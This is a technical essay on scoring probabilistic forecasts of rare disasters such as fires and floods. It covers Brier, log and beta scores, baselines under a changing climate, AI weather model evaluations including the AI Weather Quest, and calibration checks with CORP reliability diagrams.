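The Brier and log scores differ because they weight decisions differently. For smooth proper scores, the slope of the expected loss is (f − q) × w(f), where f is the forecast, q is the true probability and w(f) is a nonnegative weight. The weight is constant for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(f(1 − f)), which is about 1,000 at a forecast of 0.1%, 100 at 1% and 4 at 50%. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Schervish, interpret the weight at each probability as the importance of people who would act at that threshold.

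If someone acts when the chance of disaster exceeds a threshold t, a wrong forecast misleads them only if t lies between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% misleads people with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and a forecast of 5% misleads those with thresholds between 1% and 5%. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally, so it gives only 1% of its weight to people who would act on a chance below 1%, even though they are the people the forecast is for when a disaster is bad enough to justify precautions at such low odds.

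### Excess scores in simulated worlds

Evaluators can't compute an excess score for a real disaster because they don't know its true probability. But they can compare two forecasters on the same cases. The unavoidable loss is the same for both, so the expected difference between their raw scores equals the difference between their excess scores.

Simulations offer a more direct method. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity. They ran 15 cities, paused each at two points, and replayed the game from each pause 1,000 times with different random numbers. They treated the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability. They scored forecasts with excess Brier scores when the true probability was between 5% and 95%, and with excess log scores for 940 rare-event questions at or below 5%.

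All 24 language models overestimated the probability of the rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the average true probability was 1.5%. None of them beat a constant forecast of 5%, although the comparison was unfair because that constant was chosen with the knowledge that no true probability exceeded 5%. The models probably could not have reached an excess of zero, because the replays started from the full state of the game and the models had only a written report of it.

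### For and against the log score

The best argument for the log score is its link to likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to everything that happened. If two forecasters' total log scores differ by two bits, one of them gave the whole record four times the probability that the other did. This is roughly the gap between the 0.1% and 0.01% models in the thousand-cell example. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the better forecast is the one that gave the observed data a higher probability, and that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score.

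Every score for a yes-or-no event is "local", meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened, because a forecaster who gives a fire 2% has also given "no fire" 98%. People also often argue for the log score because it is the only strictly proper local score for events with more than two possible outcomes, but that is no reason to prefer it for yes-or-no events.

The main argument against the log score is that if one event occurs after being given a probability of zero, the average score is infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Two of the models that Phelps and Woolford tested gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and were wrong, so their log scores were infinite and they could not be compared statistically with the other models. Weather ensembles have the same problem. If none of 64 runs produces a storm, the raw estimate is 0%, although that result is consistent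 with a chance of 1% or more.

An infinite penalty is arguably fair to a forecaster who really claims certainty, but a zero from an ensemble usually means only that there were too few runs. Evaluators therefore tend to adjust such forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that there are many ways to do so and that it is hard to justify one over another. If an event occurs after a forecast of zero, the penalty is 6.6 bits when the evaluator raises zeros to 1%, and 19.9 bits when the evaluator raises them to one in a million.

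Adjusting forecasts before scoring them also changes forecasters' incentives. If the evaluator clips forecasts so that anything below 1% counts as 1%, honest reporting still gets the best expected score, but a forecaster who believes 0.01% does just as well by reporting 1%. On a fire map where the base rate is 0.07%, this would erase most of the differences between models. Blending each forecast with a small share of a 50% forecast is worse, because the score is no longer proper. If the evaluator scores 0.99f + 0.005 in place of f, a forecaster who believes 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%.

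Errors in the record cause a similar problem. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and the record is wrong in 1% of cases, in either direction. The record will then show an event in about 1.1% of cases, and a forecaster who states 1.1% will on average outscore one who states the true chance. This affects every proper score, but the log score penalizes the accurate forecaster by about 10 bits for each event recorded by mistake. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows that such errors can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities, and cites an error rate of 1–5% in one set of automatically resolved questions. Errors at that rate are tolerable for events with a chance near 50%, but they make scores unreliable for events with a chance of one in a thousand.

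### Choosing the weight with the beta family

An evaluator who finds the Brier score too lenient on low forecasts and the log score too harsh on zeros can choose a different weight. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, use a family of scores that Buja and colleagues had proposed in 2005. Its weight has two parameters, α and β:

w(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1).

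If the event happens, the loss is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from f to 1. If it doesn't, the loss is the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to f. Setting α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score, and setting α = β = 0 gives the log score.

When both parameters are positive, the ratio c = α/(α + β) is the loss from a false alarm as a share of the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing c first. The evaluator can then set the sum α + β according to how sure they are of c, since a larger sum concentrates the weight more tightly around it.

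Phelps and Woolford used α = 1 and β = 99, which makes c = 0.01 and weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 5% is then only 1.2 times as bad as a forecast of 0.1%, and a forecast of zero gets a finite penalty. But forecasts of 0%, 50% and 90% all have practically the same excess score, because this score gives almost no weight to thresholds above 10%. Merkle and Steyvers call such scores "practically non-strict". They are a poor choice if anyone will also use the forecasts for decisions that require high confidence.

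The choice of score can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. The person who ranked third on the Brier score ranked last on the log score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, though with so few people and events, much of the disagreement could be chance.

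Their larger comparison, of 624 people, is more worrying. On the Brier score, the crowd's average forecast beat 519 of them, or 83%. On a beta score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which emphasises low probabilities, it beat only 333, or 53%. The crowd was good at predicting that nothing would change, but in doing so it gave low probabilities to some changes that did happen. An evaluator who picked α and β after seeing the results could have argued either that the crowd was wise or that it was mediocre.

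### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single average doesn't reveal why a forecaster did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the cases by stated probability, and let f_k be the forecast in group k, o_k the share of that group's cases in which the event happened, and o the overall base rate. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

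where

- reliability is the average of (f_k − o_k)² over all cases,
- resolution is the average of (o_k − o)² over all cases,
- uncertainty is o(1 − o).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separates riskier cases from safer ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

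The three forecasters from the imaginary district with two fires in ten days illustrate the split. A gave a 20% chance of fire every day. B said 60% on the two fire days and 30% on the others. C said 50% on four days, two of which had fires, and 0% on the rest.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.104 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.104 |
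| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.100 |

C has the best score by a narrow margin, but relabelling B's forecasts would bring B's score down to zero. An evaluator who published only the last column would hide that B has the most useful information.

The split is exact only if all forecasts in a group are identical. Evaluators often use wide groups such as 0–10%, which is a bad idea for disasters because nearly all the forecasts may fall into one group, where 0.1% and 5% count as the same.

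For rare events, the uncertainty term makes up almost all of the Brier score. Suppose 100 fires occur in 100,000 cells. A calibrated forecaster gives a 0.8% chance of fire to each of 10,000 cells, which contain 80 of the fires, and about 0.02% to each of the rest. This forecast is impressive and useful because it places four fifths of the fires in a tenth of the map. But its resolution is only 0.0000054, against an uncertainty of 0.000999, so its Brier score is just 0.5% better than that of a forecaster who gives every cell the base rate. Its log score is 17% better than that forecaster's.

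### Averages over mixed base rates

Uncertainty is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.001 at 0.1%, so when a test mixes common and rare events, the common ones dominate the average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

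The log score reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. Perfect foresight of the rare events lowers the average score by 0.14 bits compared with forecasting the base rates. The other forecaster's improvement on the coin flips lowers it by 0.16 bits if it comes from calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%.

The same effect makes raw scores from different years hard to compare when the climate is changing. In the hypothetical district described earlier, the chance of a major fire is 0.5% on ordinary days and 5% on severe ones. If severe days go from 10% to 30% of the year, the expected Brier score of a forecaster who keeps stating these correct probabilities nearly doubles, from 0.0092 to 0.0177, although the forecasts are as good as before. To judge whether a forecaster has got worse, the evaluator has to measure skill against a baseline on the same cases.

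### Which scores to report

For rare disasters, the log score is the better default main measure, because the Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 0.1% as for one of 1%. Evaluators should still publish the Brier score with its three parts, since it is less sensitive to a few extreme forecasts and to errors in the record. Paleka and colleagues also recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration, because every common measure has problems.

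Some choices have to come before the evaluator sees any outcomes:

1. Require forecasters to state probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Whoever runs an ensemble should decide what "none of 64 runs" means, because they know the most about its weaknesses. If zeros remain, report how many there were and how many preceded events, and use a floor well below the base rate.
2. Sort the cases into bands by their base rate in earlier records, and report each band separately with its number of cases and events. Sorting by outcome would distort the scores.
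3. If the people who will use the forecasts can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, add a beta score with the matching c, and publish α and β.

The evaluator should score forecasters on the same cases and report the average difference between their scores. If the log and Brier scores rank the forecasters differently, the evaluator should find out which forecasts cause the difference. When one forecaster loses on the log score because it gave very low probabilities to a few events, the evaluator should first check that those events actually happened. If they did, anyone who would have acted on a 1% chance should use the log score's ranking.

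## Choosing a baseline when the base rate is moving

To measure skill, evaluators compare a forecaster with a baseline on the same cases. JWGFVR name the usual baselines as random chance, climatology (the base rate for the place and season) and persistence, which assumes that present conditions will continue. Evaluators often report the comparison as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss / baseline's average loss).

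This form works for the Brier and log scores, on which a perfect forecast scores zero. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster appears skilled. Suppose a district's average daily chance of fire rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, from 1% in year 1 to 2.9% in year 20. In year 21 it is 3%, and a forecaster predicts a 2.4% chance every day. The table shows the forecaster's expected skill on the log score against four baselines, assuming that the first three reflect the true rates exactly and that the operational forecast is calibrated.

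| Baseline | Forecast for year 21 | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 years | 1.95% every day | +1.3% |
| Average of the last 7 years | 2.6% every day | −0.3% |
| Straight-line trend | 3% every day | −0.5% |
| Existing operational forecast | 11% on a fifth of days, 1% on the rest | −19% |

This forecaster gives the same probability every day, and that probability is too low. An evaluator who used only the 20-year average as a baseline would still call it skilful.

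### Apparent skill from mixed climates

*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows that pooling forecasts from places with different climates can make unskilled forecasts look skilled. It uses the example of a planet with two small islands, one warm and one cool, where nobody can predict the weather. The forecasts for each island are random draws from that island's climate, and the event is a temperature above zero. The forecasts have no skill on either island alone, but scoring them together gives positive skill, which grows as the difference between the two climates grows. If the islands' average temperatures differ by two standard deviations, the pooled Brier skill is about 46%. The pooled score is misleading because its baseline is the combined base rate of 50%, which is wrong for both islands.

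The same thing happens with rare events. Suppose half of all days fall in a quiet season with a 1% daily chance of fire and half in a dangerous season with a 4% chance, and a forecaster knows only which season it is. The forecaster gives every day in a season the same forecast, so the forecaster's AUC-ROC (the chance that a random fire day has a higher forecast than a random day without fire, counting ties as half) is 0.5 within each season, the same as guessing.

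In the pooled data, 80% of fire days fall in the dangerous season, compared with 49% of days without fire. A random fire day has a higher forecast than a random day without fire with probability 0.8 × 0.51, or 0.41, and the two forecasts tie with probability 0.50. Counting a tie as half gives an AUC-ROC of about 0.65. On the Brier score, the pooled baseline of 2.5% has an expected loss of 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0244. Forecasting 4% in the dangerous season and 1% otherwise lowers the loss by 0.015² = 0.000225, a skill of about 0.9%. On the log score, the skill is 4.2%.

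Even a Brier skill of 0.9% is hard to achieve when events are rare. The forecaster in the previous section that placed four fifths of the fires in a tenth of the map had a Brier skill of only 0.5%, though its fires were rarer. Whether the 0.9% counts as skill depends on what the users already knew, which includes the season. If the dangerous half consisted of hot, windy days scattered through the year, identifying them a week ahead would be a real achievement.

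Pooling seasons with different base rates can inflate even scores that don't depend on the base rate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, chose the ROC skill score (2 × AUC-ROC − 1) as their main measure for extreme rain and heat. Rarity doesn't affect this score among cases of one kind, but in the example above the score is 0 within each season and 0.31 for the pooled data. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for an extreme separately in each map cell, which deals with differences between places but leaves differences between seasons if one threshold serves the whole year.

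Pooling also gives more weight to places where the event is common. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day across the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, after removing the hits expected by chance. The pooled score was 0.415. When they divided the map into six groups by how often such rain fell, the weighted average of the groups' scores was about 0.28. The forecasts did better in wetter areas, which supplied most of the hits.

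Hamill and Juras recommend scoring groups with similar base rates separately, if each has enough cases. Another remedy is to define the event by a local percentile, as *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) does, so that it is equally common in Helsinki and Madrid. Hamill and Juras also advise running a climatological forecast through the scoring code to check that it scores zero, which takes little effort and would catch many of these errors.

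A warming trend can create apparent skill in the same way. If the two halves of the example are the first and second decades of a record, a forecaster that knows only the year gets the same AUC-ROC of 0.65. Barnston et al. (2010) found a similar effect in real seasonal forecasts, where temperature forecasts had more skill than rainfall forecasts partly because they correctly raised the chance of above-normal temperatures to match the warming trend. Knowing the trend helps in setting a ten-year fire budget but not in choosing which day to call in extra crews. Evaluators can separate skill at predicting the trend from skill at picking days by scoring each year on its own or using a baseline that moves with the trend. Local percentiles are less helpful here because updating them every year would change what counts as an event.

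### What it means to beat each baseline

The full-record average is the easiest of the four to beat when risk is rising, but it is also very common. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* describes a 30-year average as the usual standard. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, uses 1990–2019. It acknowledges that the climate drifted during this period, especially in temperature, but does not correct for the drift. The midpoint of that period is about 15 years before the benchmark's 2020 test forecasts, so a forecaster may beat the baseline only because it has learned that the world has warmed.

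A trailing average uses only the most recent years, so a forecaster must do more than discard an outdated base rate to beat it. But the average lags behind a steady rise, so a forecaster that accounts for the trend can beat it slightly without any information about particular days. A fitted trend baseline removes that advantage if the trend is estimated well. Beating this baseline shows that the forecaster can identify dangerous days or seasons, or that it detected a change in the trend.

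The forecast already in use is the most useful baseline for someone deciding whether to switch systems. Zhao and colleagues compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast for 2020. For hot extremes, the AI models tended to be better up to three days ahead and worse after that. A comparison with climatology would have been less informative, because both kinds of model might have beaten it at every range. For fires, the existing system may be a fire danger index, whose values aren't probabilities. The evaluator should first convert each index value into a probability, using how often fires followed that value in earlier years. Otherwise the AI system could get a better Brier score just because the index uses a different scale.

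Persistence, which forecasts that current conditions will continue, is a good additional baseline when conditions change slowly. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026), which tests an AI model of the ocean, uses a damped version that shrinks today's departure from the average towards zero as the forecast reaches further ahead. It fits the rate of shrinkage to the test data, which gives the baseline an advantage and makes a model's win against it more convincing.

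Evaluators should also check which years went into the baseline. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of tropical Africa, built its baseline from the 30 years before each test year, and added the two days on either side of each date to get more observations. Its satellite record covered only 1998–2014, so for that record it used every other year, including those after the test year.

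### How long the trailing window should be

A long window averages out chance, but a short one is more up to date. Let p be the base rate, m the number of cases a year, d the yearly drift in the base rate and n the length of the window in years. An average over the last n years describes the situation about n/2 years ago, so it is off by about dn/2. Its sampling variance is p(1 − p)/(nm), or about p/(nm) for a rare event. The expected squared error is therefore about

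(dn/2)² + p/(nm).

Its slope with respect to n is d²n/2 − p/(n²m). Setting this to zero gives the best length:

n³ = 2p / (m d²).

With a base rate of 2%, 100 cases a year and a drift of 0.1 percentage points a year, n³ is 400 and the best window is about 7 years. The typical error is then about 0.64 percentage points, nearly a third of the base rate itself. Windows of 3 and 15 years both give about 0.83 points. (Forecasting a full year ahead adds half a year to the lag, which barely changes the best length.)

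Because of the cube root, the best window is fairly insensitive to the rate of drift, which helps because evaluators rarely know that rate well. The best window is about 12 years if the drift is half as fast, and between 4 and 5 years if it is twice as fast.

The derivation assumes steady drift and independent cases, and neither assumption is quite true of fires. If one dry spell affects many neighbouring cells, 100 cases may carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, and the best window grows to about 16 years. If the base rate jumped at a known date, for example when a new power line opened, the window should start at the jump.

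### The stationarity debate

The debate over whether to use a moving baseline is part of an older one in water management. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) define stationarity as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". Engineers throughout the developed world had designed dams, drains and flood defences on this assumption, and the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure. Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had made the assumption untenable, but they still wanted planners to use the historical record. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, they wrote that models should synthesize observations but can never replace them.

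The main reply is that knowing the risk has changed doesn't tell anyone by how much, and a poorly estimated trend can do worse than a constant. Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to N years of data and uses it to predict the next year. Under the same assumptions as before, the line has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average of those years only if the true drift is larger than the standard error of the estimated slope, which is about

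√(12p / (mN³)).

With 20 years of data, 100 cases a year and a base rate of 2%, the standard error of the fitted trend's slope is about 0.055 percentage points a year. The drift in the earlier example is larger, at 0.1 points a year, so the trend predicts the next year better than the 20-year average does, with a typical error of 0.66 points against 1.1. But the 7-year trailing average does about as well as the trend, at 0.67.

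A single river has one yearly maximum, so m is 1. If it has a 2% chance of a disastrous flood each year, the standard error is 0.55 points a year. The risk would have to rise by more than 10 percentage points over the 20 years before we could expect a fitted trend to beat a constant. So a constant can still be the better baseline for that river even if Milly and colleagues are right that the risk is changing. Evaluators can get a better estimate of the drift by pooling similar rivers or using physical models, but both add assumptions that the river's own record is too short to test.

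### Return periods under change

Engineers often describe a rare flood by its return period. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If that chance stays constant, such a flood happens once a century on average.

These meanings no longer agree when the risk rises. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% this year and grows by 0.05 percentage points each year. The flood is still a 100-year flood by this year's probability, but the average wait from now is only about 41 years, and the expected number of floods reaches one after about 47 years. The chance of at least one flood in the next 30 years is 41%, compared with 26% if the risk stayed constant.

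An evaluator should compare a forecaster's "100-year flood" with a return period from an old record only if both refer to the same years. It is clearer to ask forecasters for the probability of a flood of a given size in a named year, or over the planned lifetime of a particular flood wall.

### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a live test of AI forecasts against a recent climatology. Each week, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. ECMWF says more than 80 teams have taken part, with over 150 models. The competition shows how much the choice of baseline matters, although the events being forecast are not disasters.

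ECMWF's *Evaluation System* defines the baseline for each place and date using 20 years of past weekly data. ECMWF adds nearby dates to get 100 observations and divides them into five equally common ranges. Teams state a probability for each range, and the baseline gives each 20%. The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so a forecast that is one range off has a smaller loss than one that is four off. ECMWF totals the losses over a 13-week period before computing the skill score, because averaging weekly skill scores may give a less meaningful comparison.

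The midpoint of a 20-year window is about ten years in the past, so a forecaster can gain some skill just by knowing the trend. Suppose a place warms by 0.3°C per decade and its weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 2°C. The hottest of the five ranges now occurs about 24% of the time, and a forecaster that knew only this shift would have a skill of about 1.3%. If the standard deviation were 1°C, its skill would be about 5%.

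Even so, climatology is hard to beat three or four weeks ahead. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five models beat it at both ranges in September–November 2025, and seven in December–February. Only one of the leading models, MicroDuet, was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based forecast for all three variables at both ranges, and it works by correcting ECMWF's forecasts. The best purely data-driven model had a clear advantage over ECMWF's forecast only for rainfall.

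MicroDuet's developers say in MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* that MicroDuet has twice the skill of ECMWF's forecast after standard corrections. When skill is low, doubling it can reduce the loss only slightly. If skill rose from 5% to 10%, the loss would fall from 95% to 90% of the baseline's, a reduction of about 5%.

The number of models that beat climatology has continued to rise, but this may not mean that AI forecasting is improving quickly. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (August 2026) attributes much of the increase to new entrants, whereas Talib and colleagues thought in March that teams were probably refining their systems. The number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable. Skill was also especially high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, so unusually predictable weather may partly explain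 a good season.

Live scoring uses outcomes that no model can have trained on. ECMWF tested its own AI model for this range both live and on 2007–2011, which it had kept out of the training data. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) warns that the model trained on years both before and after that period, so it may have picked up information about the trend from both sides. The live test avoids this problem, but the paper's results cover only 29 weeks. Skill at this range comes largely from events that happen a few times a year, and the December announcement of the model's experimental forecasts, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), says that a single year isn't enough to assess it fully. The model's overall skill was close to that of the physics-based forecast in both tests, which is better evidence than either result alone because the tests have different weaknesses.

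## Testing calibration as conditions change

A forecaster can beat a good baseline and still state probabilities that are too high or too low. This matters to anyone who acts at a threshold, such as a fire chief who calls in extra crews when the chance of a large fire reaches 5%. Evaluators usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability and plot one point per bin, with the bin's average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the forecasts were too low, and points below it mean they were too high.

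Many diagrams use ten bins of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), which reveals little when nearly all forecasts are below 1%. The forecaster described earlier gave a 0.8% chance of fire to a tenth of the map and about 0.02% to the rest, and fires occurred at those rates. All its forecasts fall in the first bin, so the diagram has a single point, at 0.1% on both axes. If the forecaster had picked the 0.8% cells at random, the point would be in the same place, even though fires would have followed only 0.1% of the 0.8% forecasts.

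The choice of bins also matters for common events. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different diagrams. With so few forecasts, moving a boundary slightly can shift several rainy days from one bin to the next.

### How CORP chooses the bins

They published their solution, CORP, in 2021 in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. CORP assumes only that the chance of the event never falls as the forecast rises. It groups cases with the same forecast and orders the groups from lowest forecast to highest. Wherever a group has a higher event frequency than the next group up, it merges the two and uses their joint frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. Statisticians call the result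 isotonic regression. The table applies this method to an invented set of fire forecasts.

| Forecast | Cases | Fires forecast | Fires observed | Observed frequency | CORP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 10 | 15 | 0.30% | 0.27% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.17% |
| 3% | 200 | 6 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.17% |
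| 10% | 50 | 5 | 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Fires were more frequent after forecasts of 0.2% than after forecasts of 0.5%, so CORP merges those two groups. It merges the 1% and 3% groups for the same reason. The evaluator doesn't have to choose the number of bins or their boundaries. Logarithmic axes help with rare events, because on linear axes most of the curve is squeezed into one corner.

Dimitriadis and colleagues add a "consistency band" to tell real errors from chance. They simulate outcomes many times as if every forecast probability were correct, redraw the curve each time, and shade the region that contains 90% of the simulated curves at each forecast value. If the curve from the actual outcomes falls outside the band, that is evidence of miscalibration. They also use CORP to split any proper score, including the log score, into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, much as Murphy's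 method splits the Brier score.

The band assumes that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Neighbouring cells in the same dry spell are not independent, so the band will be too narrow for most fire data. The CORP curve also fits some of the noise. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that forecasts corrected by isotonic regression have zero calibration error on the data used to fit the correction, so an evaluator should test corrected forecasts only on later data.

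### Large errors in a few cases

Many studies reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the table above, the ECE is only 0.12 percentage points, even though the 250 cases with the highest forecasts had 4 fires and the forecasts implied 11. If those forecasts were right, the chance of so few fires would be under 2%.

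Even a very large error in the highest forecasts barely changes the average error. If 25 of the 50 cases with a 10% forecast had burned, those forecasts would have been 40 percentage points too low in the places where a warning mattered most. The ECE would have risen only to 0.21 points, because those cases are less than 0.3% of the total. Evaluators should therefore publish the forecast and observed numbers of events for each band, with a separate band for forecasts high enough to trigger action.

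### Checks by period, region and regime

A diagram for a whole record can hide opposite errors in its early and late years, as with the forecaster who says 1.5% throughout while the true risk rises from 1% to 2%. CORP doesn't solve this problem, because its curve converges on the right answer if all the cases come from one fixed distribution, and a changing climate violates that condition.

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities add up to 30 fires in each half of a record, but 20 fires occur in the first half and 40 in the second. The total of 60 matches the forecast total exactly, and neither half alone is unusual enough to reject a forecast of 30 at the usual 5% level. But if the forecasts were right, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 40 would be about 1.4%. So evaluators should compare the periods with each other as well as testing each one.

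The same check is worth repeating by region, where errors can cancel in the same way, and by regime, which means a lasting state of the climate or the landscape, such as drought or El Niño. A few rules make these checks more reliable:

- Choose the groups before seeing the outcomes. With 20 independent groups and a 5% test, one will fail on average even if the forecaster is perfect.
- Divide the record into consecutive periods with similar numbers of forecast events, since equal numbers of years may leave some periods with almost none.
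- Define regimes by what forecasters knew at the time. If the evaluator picks out "bad fire years" afterwards, even good forecasts will tend to look too low in those years.
- Check one division at a time. Sixty fires spread over three periods, two regions and two regimes leave an average of five per group.

### Correcting for a base-rate shift

If the checks show that recent forecasts are too low, the evaluator can ask whether a simple correction would fix them. For a base-rate shift, the correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

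odds of fire given x = [P(x | fire) / P(x | no fire)] × base-rate odds.

The ratio in brackets measures how strongly the observed conditions x point to fire. A base-rate shift leaves it unchanged, because the warning signs stay the same. If the base rate moves from π₀ to π₁, then

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Suppose a model was calibrated when the base rate was 1%, and the base rate is now 3%. The multiplier for the odds is (0.03/0.97) / (0.01/0.99), or about 3.06. A 10% forecast has odds of 0.111, which become 0.340, or a probability of about 25%. Multiplying the probability itself by three would give 30%, and it would turn a 50% forecast into an impossible 150%.

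The accuracy of the corrected forecasts depends on how accurately the new base rate is estimated. An estimate based on 12 fires has a standard error of nearly 30% of its value, even if the fires are independent.

### Telling a base-rate shift from a changed relation

The correction fails if the relation between conditions and fires has changed. In the hypothetical district from the first section, a forecaster gives a 0.5% chance of fire on ordinary days and 5% on severe ones. The table shows how many fires its forecasts imply, and how many occur on average, in 10,000 cases under each of the three changes. In all three, 185 fires occur.

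| Change | Ordinary days: forecast / observed | Severe days: forecast / observed | AUC-ROC (0.72 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | 35 / 35 | 150 / 150 | 0.76 |
| Base rate shifts | 45 / 90 | 50 / 95 | 0.71 |
| Relation changes | 45 / 135 | 50 / 50 | 0.59 |

The evaluator can tell the last two changes apart by comparing the ratio of observed to forecast fires on the two kinds of day. The ratios are about the same after a base-rate shift but differ after a change in the relation.

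With many forecast levels, the evaluator can fit a line:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast.

A calibrated forecaster has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. A base-rate shift changes a and leaves b at 1. In the last row of the table, b falls to about 0.5. The relation may have changed even when the slope is 1, because two kinds of place with the same forecast may have changed in opposite ways. Evaluators should also compare forecast and observed fires by input, for example near new housing and far from it.

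Someone who saw only that fires had doubled might apply the odds correction to the last row anyway. The forecasts would become about 1.0% on ordinary days, where the true probability is 1.5%, and 9.4% on severe days, where the original forecast of 5% was correct. The predicted total number of fires would be almost correct, so a check of the average would pass. Of the two main scores, the excess log score would improve, falling by more than half, because the forecasts get better on ordinary days, which make up 90% of the total. The excess Brier score would worsen, more than doubling, because of the large new error on severe days.

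With 18 fires instead of 185, the last two rows would be hard to tell apart. A better satellite also produces much the same pattern as a base-rate shift, because it records a larger share of all fires. The evaluator should rule out a change in detection before correcting anything.

### Canada's 2023 fire season

In *CanadaFireSat*, Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2025) give a real but ambiguous example of a shift. They trained models on data from 2016–2021 to predict whether any part of a 100-metre square would burn in the next eight days. They used 2022 for validation and tested on 2023, when fires burned about 14 million hectares in Canada, ten times as much as in 2022. In their samples, the share of squares that burned rose from 11.5% to 19.6%, although fire weather was similar.

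The cut-off that gave the best F1 was near 0.5 in 2022 but lower in 2023. A shift in the base rate could explain this. A rise from 11.5% to 19.6% multiplies the odds of fire by about 1.9, so an output of 0.35 in 2023 would mean the same chance of fire as 0.5 in 2022. The best model's F1 rose from 51% to 60%, which Porta and colleagues attribute partly to fires being more common. An evaluator who looked only at F1 would have thought the model was performing well in the extreme season.

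However, the outputs aren't natural probabilities. Porta and colleagues selected about two quiet samples for each one with a fire, and for some models they gave fires extra weight in training. The best cut-off also depends on how well a model separates fires from non-fires, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration. A second test set for 2023 has the same fires, but its quiet samples resemble them in fire weather, land cover and time of year. On this set the best cut-off moved back towards 0.5, even though the models and season were the same. The result is a good reason to expect old cut-offs to fail in an extreme year, but it doesn't show whether the base rate or the relation changed. To find out, an evaluator would need to weight the samples back to the natural rate and draw separate reliability diagrams for 2022 and 2023.

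### Corrections learned from old data

Undersampling, the balanced training described earlier, creates an artificial base-rate shift of known size. If developers keep all the fires and a share s of the cases without fires, multiplying the model's predicted odds by s should restore natural probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that this correction works perfectly if the model is perfect on its training sample, but doesn't correct the model's errors.

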